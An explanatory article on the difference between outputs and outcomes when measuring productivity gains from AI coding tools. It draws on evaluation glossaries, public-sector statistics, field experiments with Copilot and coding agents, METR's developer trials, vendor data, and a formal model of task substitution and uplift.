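# Outputs and Outcomes in Judging the Productivity Gains of AI-Assisted Work

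## What is the difference between an output and an outcome?

An output is a countable product of work, such as a line of computer code, a report or a closed customer complaint. An outcome is the change people wanted from that product, such as a solved problem or a program in daily use. Both terms are standard in programme evaluation, the field that judges whether aid projects and public policies work. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because AI tools let people produce far more code, text and other work products than before, which does not necessarily mean that they achieve their goals sooner or better. Productivity is the amount someone produces per unit of input, so an analyst measuring it first has to decide what to count as produced.

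Suppose a team of ten programmers sells accounting software to small shops. The team starts using coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code with little step-by-step direction, and its output rises from 40 pull requests a month to 80. (A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of code changes into a project, and a colleague usually reviews it first.) The customers notice no difference. They spend as long on their accounts as they did last year, call the help line as often, and renew at the same rate. The team's productivity has doubled if it is measured by pull requests per programmer, but it has not changed if it is measured by how much each programmer does for customers.

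Several explanations fit these facts, and the count of pull requests is 80 under each of them. The agents may split work into smaller pieces, so that a change that once took one pull request now takes two. The new code may be waiting for a spring release. The team may have built things that no shopkeeper wanted. Or half the new pull requests may have fixed bugs that would have crashed the program in tax season, in which case customers noticed nothing because the work succeeded.

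### The chain from input to outcome

Evaluators call the causal sequence from effort to benefit a results chain. The usual definitions are in the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote the glossary for development aid but recommends it for the public and private sectors generally. Inputs are the money, people, materials and technology that go into the work. Activities are the actions that turn inputs into outputs. Outputs are the products, capital goods and services that result, along with any new knowledge or skills. Outcomes are the short-term and medium-term effects of the outputs, and impacts are the larger or later effects of the outcomes. Outside aid agencies, people usually call both of these outcomes.

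INTRAC, a British non-profit that trains charities in evaluation, uses a farming project as an example in *Outcomes Outputs and Impact* (2024). The outputs are the seeds that the project distributes and the people it trains. The outcomes are that farmers plant the seeds, harvest the crops, and eat or sell them. The impact is a better standard of living for the farmers' families in the long term. The project can count the seeds as soon as it distributes them, but it can't measure the harvest until the crops have grown.

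In software, the inputs are programmers' hours, salaries, computers and, increasingly, tokens. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process and providers charge for, each roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one. Firms that announce how many tokens their staff used are announcing a cost. *Contribution of Health Services*, an old chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, warns against the same mistake in discussing whole industries. It criticises measuring an industry's contribution by the jobs it provides or the supplies it buys, because these use up scarce resources, and the contribution is what the industry provides in return.

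A programmer's activity is reading old code, writing new code, directing an agent, testing, and checking colleagues' work. The outputs nest inside one another. A program consists of lines of code, each usually one instruction or part of one. A commit is a recorded bundle of changes to those lines, and a programmer may make several in a day. One or more commits go into a pull request, which a colleague reviews. If the reviewer approves, the team merges the changes into the project's main copy. The team periodically packages that copy as a release, a version that users can install. These units don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. A commit may change one line or ten thousand, and the one-line change may be the one that stops customers' invoices from disappearing.

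Outcomes begin when somebody outside the team does something different. For example, a shopkeeper installs a new release of an accounting program, keeps using it, and finishes the monthly accounts in an hour instead of an afternoon. Companies often measure only use, because it comes earlier than benefit and is easier to observe. But use doesn't always show benefit, since a shopkeeper may open the program every day only because switching to a rival is a nuisance.

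The OECD's glossary defines "assumptions" as the conditions that must be true for one level of the chain to lead to the next. For the accounting team, these include that reviewers have time to read 80 pull requests properly, that shopkeepers wanted the changes, that customers install the new version, and that it works on their machines. Doubling the pull requests doubles the benefit only if all these conditions still hold at the higher volume, and a team that has just changed how it works has little reason to assume they do.

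### Where the line falls

A software release is an outcome for the programmer and an output for the company that sells it. The programmer wanted a feature to reach users, which also depended on a reviewer, a tester and whoever decides when to ship. The company wants the release to change something in its customers' workplaces. For a shoe shop that buys the software, the release is an input, one of the costs of selling shoes.

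Aid agencies have long found that the same result can count at different levels in different projects. *Results-Based Management Tip Sheet 2.1*, a guide from Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, treats greater access to clean water as an intermediate outcome when a project must first teach a community to build wells, but places it at another level when the project is designed differently. The boundary between doing the work and producing something can also be unclear. In *How to Measure Government Productivity*, a 2006 review article, ab Iorwerth classes the number of operations a hospital performs as closer to an input measure and finished treatments as an output measure, but concedes that the distinction may be hard to make so clearly in practice.

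Although the distinction is relative, a fairly good test for any given team is whether it could guarantee the result by its own efforts. According to the OECD's *Managing for sustainable development results*, an organisation has full control over its inputs, activities and outputs but only partial control over its outcomes. The accounting company can guarantee a release in March, but not that anyone will like it. A claim that AI has raised "outcomes" therefore means little unless it specifies whose outcomes they are.

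### Real output, prices and quality

Economists use "output" in their own sense. Real output is the value of goods and services adjusted for changes in price and quality, and economic growth figures are based on it. Suppose a bakery sells 1,000 loaves at $2.00 one year and 1,100 loaves at $2.20 the next. Its sales rise from $2,000 to $2,420, or 21%. The price rose 10%, so real output rose by a factor of 1.21 / 1.10 = 1.10, which matches the extra loaves. Now suppose half of the price rise paid for better flour. The like-for-like price rose only 5%, so real output rose by a factor of 1.21 / 1.05 ≈ 1.15, or about 15%. The bakery sold the same number of loaves in both cases, but its real output is higher in the second because the loaves are better.

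For goods that people buy, the market price loosely connects the output to its benefit to the buyer. Somebody who pays $2.20 for a loaf judges it to be worth at least that much to them, so total sales are a rough measure of total benefits. But buyers make mistakes, many would have paid more than the asking price, and free software has no price to add up.

The accounting company sells subscriptions, and its customers don't pay separately for the 80 pull requests, the tests, the design meetings or the internal memos. Most work inside a firm likewise has a cost but no price. A manager who wants to know what it is worth has the same problem that government statisticians have with state schools and public hospitals, which they have worked on for half a century.

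Part of the difficulty lies in the nature of services. In *On Goods and Services*, Hill (1977) argued that services belong in "a quite different logical category" from goods and are not simply immaterial goods. He defined a service as a change in the condition of a person, or of something a person owns, that one party's work brings about for another. When a barber spends half an hour cutting someone's hair, the cutting is an activity and the shorter hair is the service. A statistician who wants to count services must therefore first decide which change to count. Hill thought this mattered in practice because "without quantity units there can be no prices". On this account, a well-chosen unit of service is already partway to an outcome, which makes faults fixed a better unit than support calls answered.

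Governments long avoided measuring the real output of public services by setting it equal to the inputs in their national accounts. As ab Iorwerth explains, this forces measured productivity growth to zero whatever happens in the schools and hospitals. It can also make an improvement look like a loss. If a government office automates cheque writing and some clerks leave, total costs fall and the accounts show a drop in real output, although the office sends out as many cheques as before and perhaps makes fewer mistakes.

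Britain began to replace the convention with direct counts in 1998. Between 1995 and 2001 government spending on services rose 35.8%, the volume of inputs rose 13.7%, and the real output of those services rose 10.9%, so productivity fell by about 2.5% (1.109 / 1.137 = 0.975). Partly because of such figures, the National Statistician asked the Oxford economist Tony Atkinson to review the methods. One principle in *The Atkinson review* (Atkinson, 2005) is that statisticians should measure government output "in a way that is adjusted for quality", and that the adjustment should reflect the additional contribution to the outcome that can be attributed to the service.

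In that phrase, "contribution to the outcome" means that a hospital which treats the same number of patients and saves more of them has produced more. "Attributable" and "incremental" mean that the hospital gets no credit for patients who recover because they gave up smoking on their own. As ab Iorwerth writes, "health care does not equate to health". The choice of method changes the figures a good deal. Statisticians at Britain's Office for National Statistics estimated in *Progress in implementing the Atkinson review recommendations* (2009) that the resulting improvements in method added 5.1 percentage points to the measured growth of government output between 1995 and 2005.

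A later British example shows the opposite of the accounting team's case. Over the 2010s the government replaced six welfare benefits with a single payment, Universal Credit, and claimants who had needed several case files now needed one. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) calculates that, with inputs constant, a plain count of files would have shown productivity falling by up to 86%, even though the reform was meant to remove duplicate work. The statistics office dropped its old measure in 2018 because it risked giving a misleading picture, and the reviewers now recommend weighting each file by the money it delivers to claimants. A programmer who replaces six overlapping routines with one makes a similar improvement, which a count of lines of code would also record as a drop in productivity.

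The reviewers also dealt with work that succeeds by preventing problems. A programme that helps people stop smoking costs little, so a measure that weights services by cost gives it little weight, even if it spares the health service expensive cancer operations later. They propose to value such a service by multiplying the cost of the later treatment by how much the service reduces the chance of needing it. The same calculation applies to the accounting team's repairs. If a pull request cuts the chance of a $200,000 breakdown in tax season from 10% to 5%, it is worth about $10,000, even though no customer will mention it. In both cases, the hard part is finding a probability estimated from evidence.

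A later review article, *To capture production or well being*, argues against including outcomes in the measure of output. It recommends that statisticians measure the volume of education and health services and weight them by unit cost, because putting a social value on them brings in subjectivity. *The Output Concept and Public Sector Services* takes a compatible view: output measures cannot in general "do double duty as outcome measures", so somebody has to measure outcomes separately. Separate measurement is also more practical for AI-assisted work. A company is unlikely to build a quality-adjusted index of its pull requests, but it can record what its teams made and what happened to customers, and check whether the two move together.

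### The case for each

People who favour outputs argue that they can be measured sooner and credited to the people responsible. A manager can count the week's pull requests on Friday and see who made them. The OECD makes the same point about responsibility in a note to its definition of outputs, which describes them as within the control of the implementing team "and attributable to it". Renewals of the accounting software come only once a year, and they also depend on its price, a rival's launch, the sales staff and high-street trade. Judged by renewals, a programmer who did excellent work on a product that failed for other reasons would look unproductive. Software also can't help anyone until it is released, so more output at least makes more benefit possible.

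People who favour outcomes reply that the benefit is the reason for doing the work at all. Medicine had this argument early. In a paper first written for a 1973 workshop, Starfield (2005) called the outcome for patients the ultimate test of medical care, but said it is not easy to determine. In the 1974 printing, *Measurement of Outcome* (1974), other measures of care qualify even as proxies only once someone shows that they influence health consistently. A proxy is a measure that people use in place of the thing they care about because it is easier or quicker to observe. Outcomes can still be used to judge a project that shares credit for a change, because the OECD's definition of attribution allows for several causes as long as evaluators take the others into account.

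Much of the disagreement is therefore about a factual question, how steadily a given output leads to a given outcome. If pull requests and customer benefit had always risen together, a manager could count pull requests instead of measuring the benefit. AI gives a reason to doubt that an old relationship will hold. The UK Statistics Authority's reviewers defend treating the cost of a public service as a minimum for its value, on the ground that a provider would not spend more on the service than it thinks the service is worth. The same reasoning used to give some support to counting code. When a pull request took a programmer two days, somebody had judged the change to be worth at least two days' pay. If an agent can produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars, that minimum drops to a few dollars. The change may still be worth thousands, but its existence is much weaker evidence that anyone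 thought so.

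## What do measures of developer productivity count?

To find out whether AI makes programmers more productive, most people count something programmers make, time their work, or ask them. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures. A typical study used about five. Measures of time were the most common, and only two of the 187 were in the category for effects on the company.

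Studies can also use the same name for different measures. For "task completion time", some studies timed tasks directly, some used developers' own percentage estimates, and others used answers on an agreement scale, so the reviewers could usually compare only the direction of a change, not its size. Measures also fall at different points between input and outcome, and AI can affect each differently.

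### Lines, commits and the share written by AI

Counting lines of code is one of the oldest ways to measure developer productivity. Lines are an output, and the number a job takes depends on who writes them. A programmer might write a sales-tax routine in 12 lines and a coding agent might write it in 40, with the same tax figure on the invoice. The extra 28 lines might catch a badly typed date or repeat a check made elsewhere in the program, but nobody can tell which from the line count.

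Commits are outputs too, and whoever does the work decides how often to record one. Even McKinsey's 2023 article *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity* warns that developers may submit smaller changes more often if managers count commits. With AI, the count can rise without anyone trying to look good, because an agent that commits after every step will record more commits than a programmer who commits twice a day.

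Companies also report the share of their code that AI wrote. This share describes how a team worked, so it measures activity, not output. If agents write 9,000 of the 10,000 lines that the accounting team would have written anyway, the share is 90% but the product is the same. If the programmers still write their own 10,000 lines and agents add 30,000 lines of tests, the share is only 75%, although the team has produced far more. The share is better evidence of how widely people use a tool. For example, METR (2026), a non-profit research group that evaluates AI systems, cites an estimate that the coding agent Claude Code wrote about 4% of the commits on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code.

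### Pull requests

A merged pull request is closer to finished work, since a colleague has normally read and accepted the change. It is still an output, and it is the main measure in some of the largest field experiments on AI and programming. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled three randomised experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. Microsoft and Accenture gave a random group of developers access to GitHub Copilot, which at that time mainly suggested code as a developer typed. They withheld it from the rest for eight months at Microsoft and four at Accenture. The manufacturer gave everyone access within a few weeks, on randomly chosen dates.

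Developers who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Commits, another count of output from the same experiments, rose 13.55%, but the standard error was 10.0 points, so the true change could be zero. A third count, builds, in which developers compile code to see whether it works, rose 38.38%. Recent hires and junior developers accounted for most of the gain in pull requests, and the researchers found no significant effect for senior or long-serving developers.

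These intervals are wide partly because many developers ignored the offer. Only 8.5% of the chosen group at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks, and the company had to send reminders. The intervals are also wide because pull requests arrive unevenly. Before the experiment, the average Microsoft developer completed 0.86 a week. In most weeks a given developer completed none, while one developer-week in the data has 892, though the researchers capped such extremes. A 26% gain on 0.86 is about 0.22 a week, or one more pull request every four or five weeks. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, and two of the paper's six authors work at Microsoft.

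Whether the extra pull requests amount to extra work depends on their size. Cui and colleagues argue that the scope of a pull request stays fairly stable within an organisation because its developers share conventions about what belongs in one. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that AI may lead developers to break the same work into smaller requests. Stable size seems a reasonable assumption for a tool that completes a programmer's lines of code, but a weaker one for agents that write whole changes, since a programmer directing several agents has a good reason to give each a small, separate job.

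The best recent evidence on agents is another Microsoft study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). It covers tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026, when Microsoft offered them Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers chose whether to use these agents, so this was not a randomised trial. The researchers used the records of colleagues who never tried either agent to predict how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without the agents. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain showed no clear sign of fading. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with a made-up starting date in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, which suggests that the adopters weren't already pulling ahead.

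The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in their own weeks without one, and 50.1% more when they used it on five days or more. People may use agents most when they have many simple changes to make, which could explain some of the increase, so the researchers treat it as associated with agent use but not necessarily caused by it.

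The Microsoft engineers already had other forms of Copilot, so the 24% is a gain beyond any from those tools and can't be compared directly with the 26% in the earlier experiments. It is also unclear what the new pull requests contained. One engineer told the researchers about splitting a huge test project into five files, a job they would never have taken on before. This may save colleagues time later, but no customer will notice it. The gain was 24.9% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and 11.4% with Claude Code, although public comparisons generally favoured Claude Code. The researchers suggest that engineers may have given the two tools different kinds of work. If so, they may have used Claude Code for the bigger jobs. The researchers are Microsoft employees and point out the company's interest in selling AI tools. They also say that a merged pull request is not the same as the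 value it delivers.

### Figures from companies that sell measurement

Several firms that sell software for tracking programmers have published results from their customers' data. These firms benefit whenever managers decide that the effects of AI need measuring, whether or not the results favor AI.

DX counts pull requests. Its first estimate, in Reock's *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x*, was a gain of about 10% across 40 companies. DX has since replaced it with an analysis of more than 400 companies from November 2024 to February 2026. According to DX's *New data*, use of AI tools rose 65% in that time, while the median company's rate of merging pull requests rose 7.76%. The mean rise was 13.1% because a few companies gained much more, with a company at the 90th percentile gaining about 44%. Reock left out teams that set pull-request targets for individual engineers, since such targets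 could inflate the count.

DX compared each company with its own past, which removes lasting differences between companies but not the effects of anything else that changed over those 15 months. The companies also went from some AI use to more. One reader complained to DX that the study was "junk" because usable coding AI hardly existed in 2024 and real adoption would have appeared as a rise of several hundred per cent. That overstates the case, but a 65% increase in use could produce a small gain even if full adoption would produce a much larger one.

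DX also writes that a 10% rise at a company with 500 engineers is equivalent to the output of 50 more engineers, without the cost of employing them. The arithmetic is right for pull requests, but a manager who takes it to mean 50 engineers' worth of benefit is assuming that the extra requests are as useful as the old ones. In the same post, DX warns about "false velocity", its term for more merged pull requests without better business results.

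In *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, Harding (2026), who runs the code analytics company GitClear, used its data on individual developers to examine 2,172 developer-weeks from late 2025. The AI tools' own records showed who used them and how much. Non-users made 4.3 commits a week, regular users 22.5, and the heaviest users 61. On a measure that combined commits with GitClear's own measure of lasting code changes, regular users scored 4.2 times as high as non-users but only 25% higher than they themselves had in the same weeks a year earlier.

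Most of the gap probably reflects who the heavy users are. Harding suggests that senior engineers try new tools early and that start-ups adopt them fastest. The median developer at a start-up already pushes 89% more lasting code than one at a large enterprise. Developers may also use AI most in weeks when they are already working intensely. The 25% is not purely an effect of AI either, because these developers had another year's experience. Some of them may also have been using AI in 2024, which would make the figure too low. Regular users also rewrote or deleted 87 lines a week soon after writing them, compared with 9 for non-users, so some of their extra commits were repairs to code only days old.

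The same problem affects claims about teams. Platform Engineering (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 20 million pull requests by Jellyfish, another vendor, teams with high AI adoption merged about twice as many, but it is unclear from the summary whether they are being compared with their own earlier work or with other teams. In DX's *AI productivity gains*, the company's founder, Abi Noda, warns against comparing users with non-users, because the users were often already the people who coded the most. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used Jellyfish data from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI at different times, which is a stronger design. They found that coding productivity rose but that the gain did not fully pass through to the software the firms produced.

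### Time per task

Researchers can avoid splitting and padding if they fix the task first and time it, as Becker and colleagues did in METR's 2025 trial. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 jobs. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

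The quantity they estimated was

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

with an adjustment for the difficulty that the developers had forecast. A negative S means that AI saves time. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. In other words, a job that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes when the developer could use it.

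Time per task is the hours of input per unit of output. It measures productivity only if the finished tasks are equally good and equally worth doing in both groups. The trial came fairly close to this, because developers chose the tasks before a coin toss assigned each one to a group, and strict reviewers on these projects reject poor work. A company that measures time per task outside an experiment has neither safeguard. Its average can fall because AI brings in many small, easy tasks that nobody would have bothered with before.

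The trial's result is now old. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and they all knew the code they were working on very well, which leaves an assistant less to add. Becker and colleagues wrote that the finding did not rule out a speedup for the same developers with later models.

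METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, mainly to explain why they didn't trust them. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include no change.

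METR's experiment went wrong because developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do about half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

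Suppose a developer has nine jobs that each take 2 hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on each. A tenth job takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. Over all ten jobs, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 19.1, or by about half. If the developer withholds the tenth job from the experiment, the experimenter sees 18 hours fall to 17.1 and reports a saving of 5%.

Timing tasks had also become harder, because developers would start an agent on one task and work on something else while it ran. If someone sets agents to work on three tasks at nine o'clock and all three are finished by ten, each task can be counted as taking either an hour or twenty minutes. METR expects that its estimates of the speedup are too low because of the missing people and tasks. It thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much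 faster.

In an outside reanalysis of the remaining data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%. This suggests that the developers had some idea of where AI would help, so the tasks they withheld may have been ones with larger gains. The reanalysis can't show how large those gains would have been, because nobody timed the withheld tasks.

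METR has considered several replacements, each with a drawback. It could set everyone the same task, but then developers would no longer be doing their own work. It could randomise people instead of tasks, so that some developers always use AI and others never do, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to join the group without AI.

### Hours that developers believe they save

A manager can ask people in a survey how much time AI saves them. Their answers are about an input, the hours that go into the work, and they rely on guesses about how long the task would have taken without AI.

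METR's first trial tested such guesses. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. It had actually added 19%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut. The developers had several years' knowledge of their projects and had just done the tasks, so there is little reason to expect better guesses in an ordinary staff survey.

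Wittig and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern across the literature. Of 90 results based on people's perceptions, 64 (71%) were positive, compared with 42 of 77 (55%) based on objective measurement. They call this test exploratory because they often took several results from a single paper. Part of the difference may also come from the questionnaires. Someone who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that the tool made things worse, and there is no way to tell which from the answer.

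Even when developers correctly report how many hours they saved, the report doesn't show how they used those hours. According to DX, developers at its client companies report saving time, but pull requests have not risen in proportion, and DX has not fully established where the time goes. In its interviews, some developers described a "net-zero" effect, in which the time they saved writing code went to checking and fixing the AI's code. For this reason, METR (2026) tried to ask separately, in a survey published in May, how much faster people work and how much more valuable their work is to them, their team or their leadership.

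Self-reports still have some use. Developers who turn down paid work because they would have to give up AI show that they value the tool, whether it saves them time or removes drudgery. People also seem able to like a tool's effects while doubting the tool. In the studies that Wittig and colleagues reviewed, results on productivity leaned positive, but five of the eight results on how developers judged the tools were negative, mostly because of wrong or invented code.

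### Delivery metrics and SPACE

Software managers widely used two frameworks before coding agents arrived. One comes from DORA, Google's DevOps Research and Assessment team. Its best-known metrics include deployment frequency (how often a team puts changes into live use), lead time for changes (how long a change takes to get there), how often a deployment causes a failure, and how quickly the team recovers. McKinsey's article calls the DORA metrics the closest thing the industry has to a standard and describes them as good at measuring outcomes.

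A deployment is an outcome for the programmer, but for the company it is an output, as a release is. AI can raise deployment frequency by supplying more small changes to deploy, and it can shorten the average lead time if many of those changes are trivial. The failure metrics better reflect customers' experience, because customers notice when the program crashes. McKinsey itself warns that teams that push for speed or frequency may let quality slip.

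In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (2026), software consultant James Shore defines productivity as value produced divided by money spent. If two teams build the same program, the one that finishes first is more productive, but otherwise speed is only one component of productivity. Shore also sees no objective unit for speed, because features, bugs and the "story points" teams use to estimate work all vary in size.

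The other framework, SPACE, comes from researchers at GitHub and Microsoft. The letters stand for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. A team has to choose its own metrics for each, so SPACE has no single place on the chain. Activity covers counts of code, which AI can raise in the ways already described. Programmers' satisfaction may improve when an agent takes over tedious tests, even if the product stays the same. Performance covers customers only if the team chooses a metric that concerns them.

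SPACE is meant to stop managers from relying on one number. Researchers studying AI have mostly not followed it. Of the 27 studies in Wittig and colleagues' review that explicitly examined productivity, five used SPACE and none measured well-being.

### The McKinsey dispute

In 2023, before coding agents were common, programmers and consultants argued publicly about which of these things a company should measure. McKinsey had announced a method that nearly 20 companies were already using. It kept the DORA and SPACE metrics and added four of its own:

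- the time that developers spend in the "inner loop" of writing, building and testing code, as against the "outer loop" of integrating and releasing it;
- a survey, the Developer Velocity Index, that compares a company's tools and practices with those of its peers;
- an analysis of what each individual contributes to the team's list of tasks;
- a score for the skills of the company's developers.

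McKinsey argued that software development had gone unmeasured for too long while sales and customer service were held accountable. It reported that, among its clients, customer-reported defects fell by 20% to 30% and customer satisfaction ratings rose by 60 percentage points. These are good outcomes, but McKinsey gave no comparison group and was selling the method.

Kent Beck, who created extreme programming, a software development method, called the article "absurd and naive". He then wrote a reply with Gergely Orosz, a former engineering manager who publishes a newsletter for software engineers. Their reply, *Measuring developer productivity?*, divides software work into effort, output, outcome and impact. Output and outcome mean much the same as they do to evaluators. Effort is planning and coding. Impact is the value that comes back to the company, such as revenue, which is a narrower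 meaning than the OECD's. Beck and Orosz argue that nearly all of McKinsey's own additions measure effort or output.

In one of McKinsey's examples, a company found that its most talented developers were spending "excessive time" on design sessions and on coordinating with other teams, so it changed their roles to let them code more. This would raise the time they spent in the inner loop. Whether it helped customers depends on what the design sessions were for, since a good one can stop a team from building the wrong thing. The metric has also become harder to interpret. If agents now do much of the coding, a developer may spend less time in the inner loop because the tools are working.

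Orosz and Beck's main objection was that people change their behaviour once someone measures it. Beck had seen this at Facebook, which began surveying its developers about how they felt about their work. The answers were useful for about a year. Then the company reduced them to a score, the score began to appear in performance reviews, and directors pressed managers to raise it. Eventually managers offered developers good reviews in return for top marks on the survey. At Uber, Orosz reports, some managers set monthly targets for "diffs", the company's term for pull requests, and engineers met them easily by making each diff smaller. The number of lines hardly changed, but the systems that automatically test each diff had to do far more work. Neither case involved AI, but with a coding agent, engineers can split their work this way with almost no effort.

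Beck and Orosz concluded that the earlier in the chain a company measures, the easier the measuring is, but the more likely it is to go wrong. Profit comes later in the chain, and nobody can say how much of it a particular engineer earned. In the second part of their reply, they conceded that people also game measures of outcomes. One star salesperson made willing buyers wait until the end of the quarter in case their purchases were needed to meet a quota. A recruiter got every candidate to accept by promising some of them bonuses ten times larger than the ones they received.

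McKinsey and Beck both rejected lines of code and commits as measures, and both praised DORA. They disagreed mainly about measuring individuals. McKinsey thought managers could learn something from each developer's contribution, whereas Beck held that individual productivity can't be measured because too many other people and events affect the result.

As alternatives, Orosz and Beck suggested that a team should deliver the business results it has committed to and produce at least one thing that customers can see every week. They call the weekly delivery an output and describe it as very hard to achieve. Coding agents have probably made it much easier, since a team can meet the target with minor visible changes. In his final version, Beck asks for weekly delivery of "customer-appreciated value", which a team can check only by finding out what customers thought.

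## Why can tasks get much faster while value rises less?

When AI makes some tasks quick, people change which tasks they do. This is called task substitution. An engineer who never built the team a dashboard because it would take two days may build one in twenty minutes with a coding agent. The agent does two days' work but doesn't save the engineer two days, because the engineer wouldn't have built the dashboard without it.

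Cunningham (2026), a METR researcher, gives a personal example in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, in which five minutes a day with ChatGPT produces literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. This speedup of nearly 100 times seems to fit sixteen hours of work into an eight-hour day. Cunningham guesses that the true gain is far below a doubling, because AI mostly speeds up reviews, fact checks and charts that nobody would otherwise have spent the time on.

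### Three measures of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises some stated quantity. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift. "Old tasks" are the tasks a person would do in a typical day without AI, and "new tasks" are those the same person does once AI is available, including any done without it.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
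- Uplift on new tasks is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Value uplift is the worth of what the person achieves with AI, divided by the worth of what they achieved without it, when they are free to change their tasks.

METR's first example is an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour without AI. The value of the day is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, so a day that produces only one of the two is worth nothing. The engineer does best by giving half the day to each, however fast either one is. At an hour apiece, that makes 4 documents and 4 pull requests, with a value of √(4 × 4) = 4.

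AI then cuts the time per pull request to half an hour but doesn't change the time per document. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of work and now produces 4 documents and 8 pull requests.

- Old tasks: the 4 documents and 4 pull requests took 8 hours and would now take 4 + 2 = 6. The uplift is 8 / 6, or +33%.
- New tasks: the 4 documents and 8 pull requests take 8 hours and would have taken 4 + 8 = 12. The uplift is 12 / 8, or +50%.
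- Value: √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, against 4 before. The uplift is about +41%.

In the second example, a pull request takes 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it, so the engineer's four hours of coding a day produce 4 pull requests instead of 0.8. The tasks the engineer did in a day before AI took 8 hours and would now take 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours, an uplift of 67%. The tasks the engineer does in a day with AI take 8 hours and would have taken 4 + 20 = 24 hours without it, an uplift of 200%. Value rises from √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, an increase of 124%. All three figures describe the same change, so the engineer could honestly report being either three times as productive or two-thirds more productive.

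### Why value uplift lies between the other two

The order is the same in both examples, and it always is if doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much and the person always picks the most valuable mix of tasks that fits into the day. Let T be the hours in the day, O the uplift on old tasks, N the uplift on new tasks, and V₀ and V₁ the value of the day without and with AI.

With AI, the old tasks take only T / O hours, so the person could do O times as much of the old mix in a day, which would be worth O × V₀. They would not have chosen a less valuable mix, so V₁ is at least O × V₀.

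Without AI, the new tasks would take N × T hours. The person could therefore have done 1/N of the new mix in a day, worth V₁ / N. They chose the old mix instead, so V₀ is at least V₁ / N. Together these give

O ≤ V₁ / V₀ ≤ N.

The second example shows both steps. With AI, the engineer could have scaled up the old mix to 6.67 documents and 1.33 pull requests, worth about 2.98, but chose a mix worth 4. Without AI, the engineer could have made a third of the new mix (1.33 of each), worth 1.33, but chose a mix worth 1.79.

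METR credits the inequalities to Konüs (1924), who was working on the cost of living. Suppose butter doubles in price and a family switches partly to margarine. Pricing the family's old shopping basket at the new prices overstates the harm, since the family no longer buys that basket. Pricing the new basket at both sets of prices understates the harm, because the family bought more butter when it was cheap. The true rise in the cost of living lies between the two. METR's version uses hours instead of money, and AI reduces the hours that some tasks take. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the formal model. It also shows that, under the same scaling assumption, value uplift equals how many times longer the person would have to work without AI to achieve something equally valuable, so value uplift has a meaning even when nobody can put a figure on value.

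### Cadillac tasks

The time AI saves can be measured on the tasks people did before or on the tasks they do now, and the two measures differ more when AI changes the relative time tasks take by more. Suppose an analyst makes two charts a week, and each takes an hour. An agent cuts the time to ten minutes, and the analyst now makes twelve a week. The agent saves 100 minutes measured on the original two charts and 600 minutes measured on all twelve. We can infer only that each of the ten extra charts is worth between ten minutes and an hour of the analyst's time, because the analyst makes them when they take ten minutes but didn't when they took an hour. If each is worth fifteen minutes, the analyst gains five minutes on each, and the total gain is 100 + 50 = 150 minutes, a quarter of the saving measured on all twelve.

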